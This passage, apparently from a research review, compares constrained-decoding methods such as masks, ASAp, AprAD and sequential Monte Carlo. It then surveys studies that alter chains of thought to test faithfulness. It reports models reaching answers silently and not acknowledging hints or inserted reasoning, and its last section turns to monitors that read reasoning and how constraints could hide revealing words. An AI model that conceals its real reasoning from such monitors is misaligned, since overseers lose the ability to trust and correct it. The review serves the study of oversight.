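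*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a light ban in documents of 1,024 tokens. Its small experimental model first plans a document in blocks and then writes the blocks in parallel. Forbidding any four-token sequence from occurring twice in a document improved perplexity slightly, from 19.4 to 19.0. Perplexity is a weak test of coherence, but the results showed no sign that a light ban did more harm as it acted on more of the text.

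The *Gatsby* lipogram is by far the longest constrained text, and it lacks coherence. Characters change gender, and Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the narrative as disjointed. Before they set the names in advance, Miss Baker could become "Miss Bakar" or "Miss Baking" from one paragraph to the next. But the model rewrote each paragraph without access to its rewrite of the previous one, which would produce inconsistencies even without a ban. This also prevented errors from building up across the book, whereas they built up within a few lines of the cobbler's story.

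## Whether better sampling removes the damage

A sampler closer to exact conditioning should improve text under the same rule if myopia causes the harm from masking, but it should help little if most of the harm comes from the requested format. In that case, letting the model reason before the mask applies should help more. Researchers have tried both remedies, mostly on short answers and code.

### Discarding whole drafts

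Rejection sampling avoids myopia because the software keeps or discards each draft as a whole, but long texts require many drafts. At an error rate of 1% per token, an error-free 1,000-token text takes about 23,000 drafts on average. Stopping each draft at its first error cuts the number of tokens generated by about 90%, but the model still writes about 2.3 million tokens to produce 1,000. A 100-token text takes fewer than three drafts on average at the same error rate, so rejection is practical for short answers.

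Lipkin and colleagues instead reject single tokens. Their sampler draws a token, checks it against the rule, and draws again if it fails, excluding tokens that have already failed. This is often much faster than checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but the chosen token has the same distribution as under a mask, so the myopia remains. Rejection can fix it only if the sampler can also discard the earlier words that led to the problem.

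Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that learns from its failed drafts, called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. In the version that Melcer and colleagues describe, it has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft without a mask.
2. If the draft breaks the rule, the software subtracts the failed text's probability from every choice that led to it.
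3. It rescales the remaining probabilities, and the model starts again from the beginning.
4. The software accepts the first draft that obeys the rule.

In the two-letter example, the rule bans AA and all four pairs are equally likely. If the first draft is AA, ASAp removes that quarter of the total probability. The next draft then starts with A one time in three, and A is always followed by B, so AB, BA and BB are equally likely, as exact conditioning requires. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that ASAp overestimates each prefix's chance of a legal ending because it lowers the estimate only after a draft fails.

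ASAp is fast when a few errors account for most failures. But a letter ban can be broken in very many ways, and ASAp has to find them one by one. In Melcer and colleagues' lipogram test, it often reached the limit of 2,000 model calls with only a few words written. For instructions on tying a tie without the letter "I", its entire output was "To create". Raters gave its texts an average of 1.72 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.56 for the mask.

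ASAp can be slow in formal languages too. Özgü and colleagues found that it took 16.6 seconds per short logical formula, compared with 3.0 seconds for a mask. They ran it as a correction that improves with each sample, but it had not converged when they stopped at 100 samples per grammar. On 11 of 14 grammars, it was further from exact conditioning than the mask was. With a full grammar for database queries, one sample took about 84 minutes.

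### Going back part of the way

After an error, a mask replaces only the offending token, and ASAp throws away the whole draft. Melcer and colleagues' own method, AprAD (approximately aligned decoding), goes back to a point in between:

1. The software subtracts the failed text's probability, as ASAp does.
2. It goes through the draft from the first token and keeps each token with a chance equal to its new probability divided by its old one.
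3. At the first token that fails this test, it discards the rest of the draft, picks a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and lets the model continue.

Suppose the draft is AA again. The probability of starting with A has fallen from a half to a third, so AprAD keeps the first A two-thirds of the time and then has to write B. Otherwise it goes back and starts with B. Overall, AB has a probability of 0.42, halfway between the correct 0.33 and the 0.5 that masking gives.

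AprAD corrects most strongly where masking distorts the output most. If the model writes B after A only once in 10,000 times, removing AA leaves almost no probability of starting with A, so AprAD nearly always changes the first letter. AB is then about 1.5 times as likely as it should be, compared with about 5,000 times under a mask.

Melcer and colleagues compared the methods on their simulated three-letter model. The table gives each method's divergence from exact conditioning, in nats, and its number of model calls per output token.

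| Banned strings | Divergence: mask | AprAD | ASAp | Calls: mask | AprAD | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AAC | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.384 | 0.154 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.177 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.64 |

ASAp's remaining divergence of 0.001 is sampling noise, which also appears when nothing is banned. For each ban that caused a measurable bias, AprAD removed between a third and seven tenths of the divergence caused by masking.

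The code test used BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and the StarCoder2 models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. The constraint forbade calls to nonexistent functions, which models often invent. For the larger model, the methods produced different programs on about a fifth of the tasks. On those tasks, 21.4% of programs passed their tests without a constraint, 22.1% with a mask, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed 8% more model calls than ordinary generation, and ASAp needed 56% more. The smaller model showed the same pattern.

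The prompt, the model and the rule were the same for all three constrained methods, so the format request can't explain the difference. By the time a mask blocks an invented function name, the program may already depend on a function of that kind, whereas AprAD can go back and try another approach. The mask did no damage here compared with free generation, but it failed to deliver most of the available benefit, which was small. Over the whole benchmark, the 15-billion-parameter model passed 30.8% of the time with a mask and 31.6% with AprAD.

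### Weighting several drafts by Z

Sequential Monte Carlo develops several drafts side by side. In Loula and colleagues' version, the basic procedure is:

1. The model adds one token to each draft under a mask.
2. The software multiplies each draft's weight by the allowed mass Z at that step.
3. When the weights become too unequal, the software draws a new set of drafts in proportion to them, so copies of strong drafts replace weak ones.

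The example with 17 permitted strings of five digits shows why this works. Suppose five of ten drafts start with 0 and five with 1. The mask removes no options from the drafts that start with 1, so each keeps a weight of 1. In the drafts that start with 0, Z is 1/2 at each of the four later digits, so each has a weight of 1/16. The five copies of 00000 have a combined weight of 5/16, and the other five drafts have a combined weight of 5. This gives 00000 1/17 of the total weight, which is its correct probability.

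In the sentence about the 30-year mortgage, a draft that had reached "mortg" would lose nearly all its weight at the next token. The software still detects the problem late, but it can now switch to a draft with better wording, unless every draft has made the same mistake.

That risk makes it important to resample while the model is still writing. Loula and colleagues note that if the software applies the weights only to finished texts, the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the divergence between exact conditioning and the mask. This divergence, averaged over texts from exact conditioning, is 0.47 nats for one five-digit string. A text of ten such strings would need on the order of 100 drafts, and a text of 100 strings more than 10²⁰. Regular resampling avoids most of this growth because it corrects each string soon after the model writes it.

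Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts. The table shows their results on three tasks, scored from 0 to 1, all with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

| Task | No constraint | Mask | Mask, weighted by Z | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Planning goals in a formal language | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

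Weighting by Z to correct the mask's bias adds about four points over the mask alone on queries and molecules, but none on planning goals. The full method adds resampling and a check on each unfinished draft. For planning goals, this check simulates a correct plan to see whether it reaches the goal the model has written so far. Much of the largest gains therefore comes from the new information this check provides about the answer. Loula and colleagues call the gains from bias correction modest and suggest that the bias may be less severe in formal languages than in ordinary prose.

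A more exact sampler can also fail to help because it reproduces the model's own probabilities, which may favor poor answers. On Gloss, a task in *GrammarRL* (2026), greedy choice scored 0.339, while sequential Monte Carlo, with ten drafts and an added check, scored only 0.236. Training a one-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to write under the grammar changed the probabilities themselves and raised the score to about 0.55, with only one draft per answer.

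### Looking ahead

Calculating future validity exactly is usually impractical, so two methods from 2026 estimate it. Dang and colleagues convert the rule into a finite automaton, a map of states and the tokens that lead from one to another. Their software works backwards from the token limit to find the states that can still reach a legal ending in time, and masks any token that leads to any other state. A stronger version also estimates how likely a legal ending is, using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, trained on samples of the language model's writing.

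Both versions ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. On function calls in JSON with 16 drafts, accuracy was 69.7% with an ordinary mask and 71.6% with lookahead. The ordinary mask left nearly 5% of outputs invalid and lookahead left none, so the whole gain could come from finishing the JSON within the token limit.

On database queries, the stronger version lowered accuracy from the ordinary mask's 59.8% to 56.2% with one draft, but raised it from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight. The number of drafts mattered more than lookahead, since going from one draft to eight with the ordinary mask raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Checking the token limit made generation 10% slower than free text, compared with 8% for an ordinary mask. The hidden Markov model made it 3 to 10 times slower.

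Özgü and colleagues use information that the masking software already has. Its parser tracks the position in the grammar, and its lexer tracks any half-finished word or symbol. The researchers generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar with Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained a small classifier to predict, from these two states and the next token, whether an output would be valid. The software then raises or lowers each permitted token's probability based on the classifier's prediction.

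On logical formulas, the fastest version that uses all this information reduced the average divergence from exact conditioning from 0.16 to 0.04 nats without slowing generation. On four database queries, it reduced the divergence for three and increased it for one, and generation took about a quarter longer. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the formulas and queries were correct more often, so their results show a closer match to the model's preferences but do not show whether task performance improved.

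Neither method would transfer easily to a letter ban. Any text without the forbidden letter can continue legally, so checking the token limit would block almost nothing extra. The parser's state would not help either, because it would record only that the letter had not appeared yet. Özgü and colleagues' classifier also needs examples of free text that obeys the rule, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced none in the 25 lipogram prompts. To avoid "unches", a sampler has to predict from meaning that "four and a half" will lead to "inches". A hidden Markov model might catch some such cases, but Dang and colleagues' only prose tests used sentences of up to 32 tokens that had to include certain words.

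### Reasoning first and constraining the answer

The other remedy keeps the myopic mask but applies it to less of the text. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns the grammar on and off at markers, so the model can alternate between free reasoning and structured passages. *Thinking Before Constraining* uses a trigger token to turn the mask on once, after the reasoning. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the answer under the mask with the draft in its context.

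*CRANE* also gives a theoretical reason to expect a gain. As Lee and colleagues summarise the proof, a model that must answer from a finite set of outputs, without reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve regardless of input length. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more sequential computation, which a better sampler for the same short answers would not provide.

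Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of math and logic problems, and counted an answer only if it was correct and valid. Writing a draft before the masked answer raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. On grade-school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. On the same word problems, averaged over several models, a single draft followed by a masked answer scored 78%, while a majority vote among 13 masked answers scored 73%.

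Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses to the mask. On 500 competition mathematics problems, describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found an average mask effect of 1.6 points across similar tasks. Much of this difference is probably due to whether the schema left room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' schema had a field for reasoning, while the schema in Reddy and colleagues' worked example has only an answer field. A model that is prompted to use an answer-only schema can still work through the problem first, but a mask forces it to answer immediately. If the mathematics tests used the same kind of schema, most of the measured loss occurred because the model could not reason before answering, and exact conditioning would not fix that.

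Writing a draft before applying the mask didn't restore all the lost accuracy either. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% of the competition problems with a plain prompt, 47.6% with the mask alone, and 58.6% with a draft followed by the mask. Across the six models, drafting recovered between a third and three quarters of the loss.

Lee and colleagues had their six open-weight models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. A separate thinking stage produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 combinations. Two-pass answers scored above the free-text baseline in 15 of the 18 pairings of model and task, so the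 second call must do more than undo the format's damage. It may correct mistakes or state the answer more clearly for the grader. Two passes use about twice as many tokens.

Lee and colleagues argue that better samplers can recover little because the mask causes so little of the loss. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% with a mask added. But they didn't test any of these samplers, and the 1.6-point drop from adding the mask isn't a strict limit on what a sampler could recover. Exact conditioning can do better than the unmasked model, as weighting by Z did on database queries. For questions that need reasoning, the evidence still favours reasoning first, because it has produced larger gains with only two passes on the kind of task where the losses occur.

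*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) tested six newer open-weight models, with up to 120 billion parameters, on copying a text and putting tags around items such as names or grammatical errors. The models could reason freely before a mask restricted their output to exact copying and valid tags. The mask reduced the share of outputs that altered the text from 34.6% to almost zero without slowing generation. But asking the models to list the items instead of tagging a copy was more accurate on four of six datasets. The remaining mistakes were about which words to tag, which a mask on the output cannot correct.

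Longer outputs made these mistakes worse. When Štulc and Drchal joined 64 news sentences into one input, the smallest model's score for tagging names fell from 56.4 to 8.5 out of 100 with reasoning off. The mask kept the long copy accurate, but the model became much worse at choosing which names to tag. When the same model was asked for a list instead, its score fell less, from 71.5 on single sentences to 50.5 on the joined text.

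### Which remedy suits code and prose

For code, the evidence favours samplers that can revise or compare drafts. A sampler that can discard a bad draft scores a few points higher because it avoids errors of content, such as invented function names and nonexistent database columns. AprAD does this with almost no extra computation. Where possible, running the unfinished program or checking its column names helps more than removing the mask's bias alone.

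For long prose under a word or letter ban, backtracking is the only remedy with good results so far. Lipograms generated with AprAD were nearly as readable as unconstrained text but took about four model calls per token. Paech and colleagues' sampler kept stories intact. None of these texts was longer than 1,000 tokens, however. ASAp can't finish texts of this kind, and none of the sequential Monte Carlo studies covers essays or stories.

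Drafting first has helped with formatted prose. Lee and colleagues found that writing freely and then converting the text to LaTeX reduced the loss in quality from 4.8–15.7 points to 0.5–7.0 points. In Reddy and colleagues' test of 256-token summaries, a language model judge preferred the drafted versions to masked summaries written in one step about 80% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from writing twice.

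A free draft is less likely to help with a word ban than with a JSON answer, where it makes the required tokens more probable and raises Z. A draft for a lipogram would be full of forbidden words, which makes the model more likely to repeat them and lowers Z. The *Gatsby* lipogram effectively tested this, since the model had Fitzgerald's paragraph in its context as it wrote under the mask. Without special training on paraphrases, the model's grammar broke down.

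### When the rule excludes the good texts

Exact conditioning samples only from the texts that the rule permits. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it writes out its working and 30% when it answers at once. A schema with only an answer field excludes every text that contains working, so the model solves 30% even with exact conditioning. Adding a reasoning field permits the working, so the model could solve 90%.

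In prose, the rule can also permit texts that nobody wants, such as those that replace a banned letter with a Cyrillic look-alike. Exact conditioning would keep such a text if the model assigned it a higher probability than a fitting sentence without the letter, and models have had little training in writing without a given letter. Better sampling makes these workarounds rarer but doesn't rule them out. In AprAD's story without the letter E, a knight gallops past "lilac valms", probably because "valleys" was forbidden.

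## Whether the answer still follows from an altered chain of thought

When a mask blocks a token in a chain of thought, the model has to continue from text it would not otherwise have written. How much this matters depends on how closely the answer follows from that text. Researchers test this by altering a step, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the answer changes.

In one school math problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model writes that 9 eggs are left, and a researcher changes the 9 to an 8. If the model then answers $16, its answer followed from the text. If it still answers $18, it may have corrected the mistake in writing, in which case the text still accounts for the answer and the chain of thought is faithful. Or it may have worked out the answer directly from the question without needing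 the written steps, in which case the chain of thought is not faithful. A researcher can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

### The original tests

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- cutting it off early and asking for the answer;
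- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue;
- having a language model reword it;
- replacing it with rows of dots.

How much the model relied on its written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, probably because the larger model could already answer more questions without reasoning.

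These chains of thought averaged only four sentences. Lanham and colleagues also note that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal computation. Each test can therefore rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but none can prove that a chain of thought is faithful.

### Seven alterations to long reasoning

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and often check their own steps. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven alterations. The same model then continued each altered text eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations.

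The table shows how much each alteration changed the length of the reasoning in the median model. The last column gives the average gain, on logic problems only, from adding "Wait" straight after an alteration at the 10% point. The gain is measured in the share of problems that a model got right in at least five of eight attempts.

| Alteration | Median change in length | Gain from "Wait" (points) |
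|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| Random characters in the current step | +18% | 2.2 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.9 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +35% | 20.5 |

The models nearly always recovered. By the five-out-of-eight standard, most scores were close to 100%, and the smallest model scored lowest. Early alterations did more harm than late ones. When the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with room to reason between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

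Recovery took extra tokens, though. The Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of reasoning in six of the nine models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote four to seven times as much after every alteration, even when the alteration was a correct step, so its figures are little help in judging the effect of any particular kind of damage.

Recovery also depended more on the model that finished the reasoning than on the one that started it. Von Recum and colleagues had some models continue each other's altered chains of thought from the 30% point. QwQ-32B succeeded on at least 97% of problems no matter which model had started. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning.

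### Why paraphrasing did more harm

Paraphrasing preserved the meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including the false statements. The researchers attribute this to the models expressing less doubt. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "let me check". Most alterations raised this share for about the next five sentences. After the Wikipedia paragraph, for instance, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and returned to the problem. After a paraphrase, the share fell to 7.6%.

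Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. They also often stopped sooner. A paraphrase at the 10% point shortened the reasoning by about 60% in four of the five models for which the researchers describe this effect. However, two of the nine models wrote more than three times as much after paraphrasing, averaged over all five points.

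The amount of altered text may matter as well as doubt, since the paraphrase replaced everything the model had written so far, while the other alterations affected only the current step. Adding "Wait" restored only about 3 points after an early paraphrase and almost nothing after a late one. It helped most when the altered text had changed to another topic, perhaps because a single prompt to reconsider is enough to correct that but not to undo the style of several pages.

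Lanham and colleagues' model performed almost as well when they paraphrased its reasoning, but its four sentences of reasoning probably contained little self-checking to remove. Of the seven alterations, paraphrasing is the most similar to a mask, which can change wording throughout a text while leaving much of the meaning intact. A logit bias against "Wait" would directly remove one way a model expresses doubt.

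### Repairing an error or ignoring it

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered numbers in the solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B wrote to mathematics word problems. They then read the responses and classed a recovery as faithful if the model explicitly identified the error before correcting it, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

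All three models recovered more often when Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number than when they added 1. In GPT-4, recoveries with a written correction became more common and silent recoveries became rarer. In the other two models, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. Because the two kinds of recovery responded differently, the researchers conclude that different mechanisms produce them.

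They also replaced ten characters in the text before the error, leaving its logic intact. This damage resembles the misspellings that a letter ban produces. Again, all three models recovered more often, but only GPT-4 did so by writing more corrections. Garbled text may therefore make a model more likely to recover from an error without making its reasoning more faithful.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, applied the same distinction to 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B on problems it had originally solved. After an altered step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model reached the right answer without correcting the error in writing 94.5% of the time. It corrected the error in writing 1.6% of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. All the models depended more on the altered text when tasks were harder, apart from one reversal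 in the reasoning-trained DeepSeek model.

| Share of altered chains that led to a wrong answer | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of alteration doesn't explain this pattern, because changing a number misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. A model has to build on its written steps when a problem is near the limit of its ability, but doesn't need them when it can solve the problem almost at once. The researchers altered only the text after DeepSeek's separate reasoning stage, so it may have recovered so often because that reasoning already contained the right answer.

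Automatically distinguishing silent recovery from written recovery is hard. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to the language model that classified Gemma's recoveries, the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97.4% of the time. They found fewer written corrections than the classifier had, so the published figures probably understate silent recovery.

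They also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers wrong. After manually checking a random sample, they judged that 24% of altered chains on that benchmark had misled the model, compared with 44% according to the original labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the rate still rises with difficulty, but by less.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve, so these models may also have recovered silently in many cases. The models often reacted to the altered text, reasoning for longer and expressing doubt more often. But a wrong step lengthened the median model's reasoning by only 16%, and the researchers did not count how often models explicitly corrected such steps.

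### Leaving no room for a written repair

If a model must answer immediately after an altered step, it can't correct the error in writing. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's preference for the correct answer.

Their measure starts with the gap between the score of the correct answer's first token and that of its strongest rival, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. If *L* is this gap with the original reasoning and *L′* the gap with the corrupted version, the result is 100 × (*L* − *L′*) / |*L*|. A value of 100 means the corruption eliminated the correct answer's lead, and zero means it had no effect. A negative value means the correct answer scored higher relative to its strongest rival after the corruption.

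On GSM8K, the average was about 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models relied heavily on the written arithmetic. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly but averaged −52.5. Gemma had no chance to correct the errors in writing, so its correct answers did not depend on the corrupted steps. This is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than a correct answer from a model that was free to continue the reasoning before answering.

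Gemma's reliance on its chain of thought on GSM8K seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that the same model silently recovered on 94.5% of those problems. The difference is probably in what happened after the altered step. Jia and Mu let Gemma write several more steps, in which it could redo the calculation from the question without mentioning the error, while Ye and colleagues required an answer at once. A silent recovery can therefore involve written work.

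In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced a step with an irrelevant fact and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They directly compared letting the model rewrite the later steps with keeping those steps unchanged. With Mistral-7B on SVAMP, another set of word problems, the answer became about 2.8 times less likely when the model could rewrite the later steps and 7.8 times less likely when it could not. Rewriting seems to have let the model repair some of the damage. With Qwen3-8B, however, the answer changed less when the later steps stayed fixed, perhaps because they already contained the correct result.

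On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, replacing a reasoning step made Mistral's answer only about 7% less likely when the model could continue freely from the new step, and 3% less likely when the continuation was fixed. The model repairing the replaced step can't explain why these drops were so small, because the answer barely depended on individual steps even when the continuation was fixed.

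Swaroop and colleagues then trained the models to depend more on their written steps, after which replacing a step had a larger effect on every task. They report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's score on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the two error margins don't overlap.

### Whether reliance fades along the chain

Ye and colleagues also looked for the step that did the most damage when corrupted, which they call the reasoning horizon. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through a chain of thought and argue that later steps contribute little or do harm. For Gemma on logic puzzles, the average fell from −22.9 at the horizon to −120.2 beyond it.

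The individual results are less consistent than that range suggests. The horizon came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in the word problems, at step 9 or 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and at step 11 or 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles. For two of the three models, the horizon in the logic puzzles was the last step, so there was no later decline to measure. Some step will always have the largest effect, so finding a horizon doesn't by itself show that reliance fades.

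The design also makes the results for late steps hard to interpret, because when the researchers corrupt step 14, steps 1 to 13 remain intact and may already determine the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their chains of thought had at most 16 steps, and they tested 100 examples per task.

Jia and Mu found a similar decline with free continuations. Errors misled Gemma 33.5% of the time when they came a quarter of the way through, and 22.5% when they came three quarters of the way through, partly because an early error has more later steps to affect. Errors led to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time with one or two steps left, and 41.0% with nine or more.

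If this pattern holds for masks, a harmful veto near the start of a chain of thought should matter more than one near the end. Von Recum and colleagues saw signs of a similar pattern in reasoning much longer than 16 steps, but they measured whether the final answer was correct, not how much it depended on the chain of thought.

### What the text leaves out

An answer can depend on a chain of thought that omits an important influence. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor guessed 42. The model writes a calculation that ends in 42 because of that hint, but never mentions the professor. Changing the calculation may still change the answer, so the written steps matter, even though they don't show why the model wrote them.

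Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore require three properties of faithful reasoning:

- it contains enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency);
- once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer (completeness);
- changing the reasoning changes the answer (necessity).

Intervention tests address only necessity. For sufficiency, the researchers measure another model's uncertainty about the answer when it is given only the reasoning. For the other two properties, they compare the answer's sensitivity to prompt tokens with its sensitivity to reasoning tokens. They also block the answer's access to the prompt or the reasoning inside the network and measure how much the answer's probabilities change.

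They checked these measures on graduate-level science questions, using only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the uncertainty measure correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocking access to the reasoning wrongly ranked DeepSeek as more faithful.

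A large change after removing the reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign of faithfulness. But this check provides little evidence for the other measures, because it uses only two models, and a meaningless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

Jia and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. They changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the written reasoning to see which change affected the answer more. As standard training progressed, the answer came to depend more on the copy in the prompt. When they let only the reasoning tokens directly shape each training update, the answer depended at least as much on the copy in the reasoning. Training therefore partly determines how closely an answer follows the written steps.

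### Whether models notice the alteration

Intervention tests could mislead if models noticed the edits and behaved differently because of them. Napa, Singh and colleagues (*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking notice such edits. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models whether anything had changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

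The models detected edits no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have edited the text. When warned, they usually did only slightly better, and often not by a statistically significant margin. This was true even of drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or replacing all of it with another model's. The models were about as good at detecting edits to their own reasoning as to other models'.

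Finding the altered step was even harder. On general knowledge questions, even with the information that an edit had occurred and what kind it was, the models located a paraphrased or missing step less than 10% of the time, but an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. In a related detection test, accuracy was well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

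The frequent use of "Wait" in von Recum and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this, because a model can object that a statement is wrong or off topic without recognising that someone else inserted it. Models also don't readily report the influence of inserted text afterwards. In an experiment described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserted reasoning changed models' outputs. When the researchers asked why, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted text in more than 90% of cases involving extreme hints.

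By the same pattern, models would probably fail to detect a mask that swaps one reasonable word for another, but they might detect an obvious misspelling. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models, because their providers don't let users supply the beginning of a chain of thought.

### From edited steps to masked tokens

No published study appears to have measured faithfulness while a mask or logit bias was acting on the reasoning. The intervention studies alter whole steps, usually once, and then let the model write freely. A mask acts on every token and leaves no obvious break in the text, because the model generates each permitted token from the text so far. A mask can also keep the model from fixing an error if it forbids the correct number or the words the model would use to correct itself.

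The closest evidence comes from models that had to reason in a particular language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this without a mask, by starting the reasoning with a sentence in the language of the question. This could reduce accuracy. When a starting sentence replaced an ordinary instruction on general knowledge questions in Swahili, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning that was in Swahili rose from 7% to 76%, but its accuracy fell from 21% to 4%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

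Zhao and colleagues then changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the altered number as its answer 12% of the time in English, but 40% to 61% of the time in the ten other languages. Reasoning in a less familiar language seems to have made the model rely more on the written reasoning, including its mistakes. This fits Jia and Mu's finding about hard problems, and shows that a late step can matter greatly if it states the result. However, the language of the question changed too, so the forced reasoning language may not be the cause. Qwen3-32B rarely copied the altered number in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because it had seen the problems in training.

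To test this directly, researchers would have a model solve the same problems with and without a mask on its reasoning, then corrupt comparable steps in both sets of solutions. They would need to keep the mask on for the masked set while the model continued from the corrupted steps, and count written corrections separately from silent recoveries. They would also have to account for difficulty, because a mask that made the problems harder could make answers follow the text more closely. If they counted only changed answers, they would record this as greater faithfulness even if the model had become less accurate.

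## Whether constrained reasoning can still be monitored

Even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, a supervisor has to recognise from the text what the model is doing. The supervisor is usually a second language model, called a monitor, which reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. Constraints might help the monitor by keeping the reasoning in a readable language and form. They might also remove the words that would have revealed the misbehaviour, while leaving the model's computation the same. No published study appears to have run a monitor on reasoning written under a mask, so most of the evidence concerns instructions and training.

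### Why developers value readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, have to write down some of their reasoning on hard tasks because only the written tokens carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but this habit is less dependable because training could change it.

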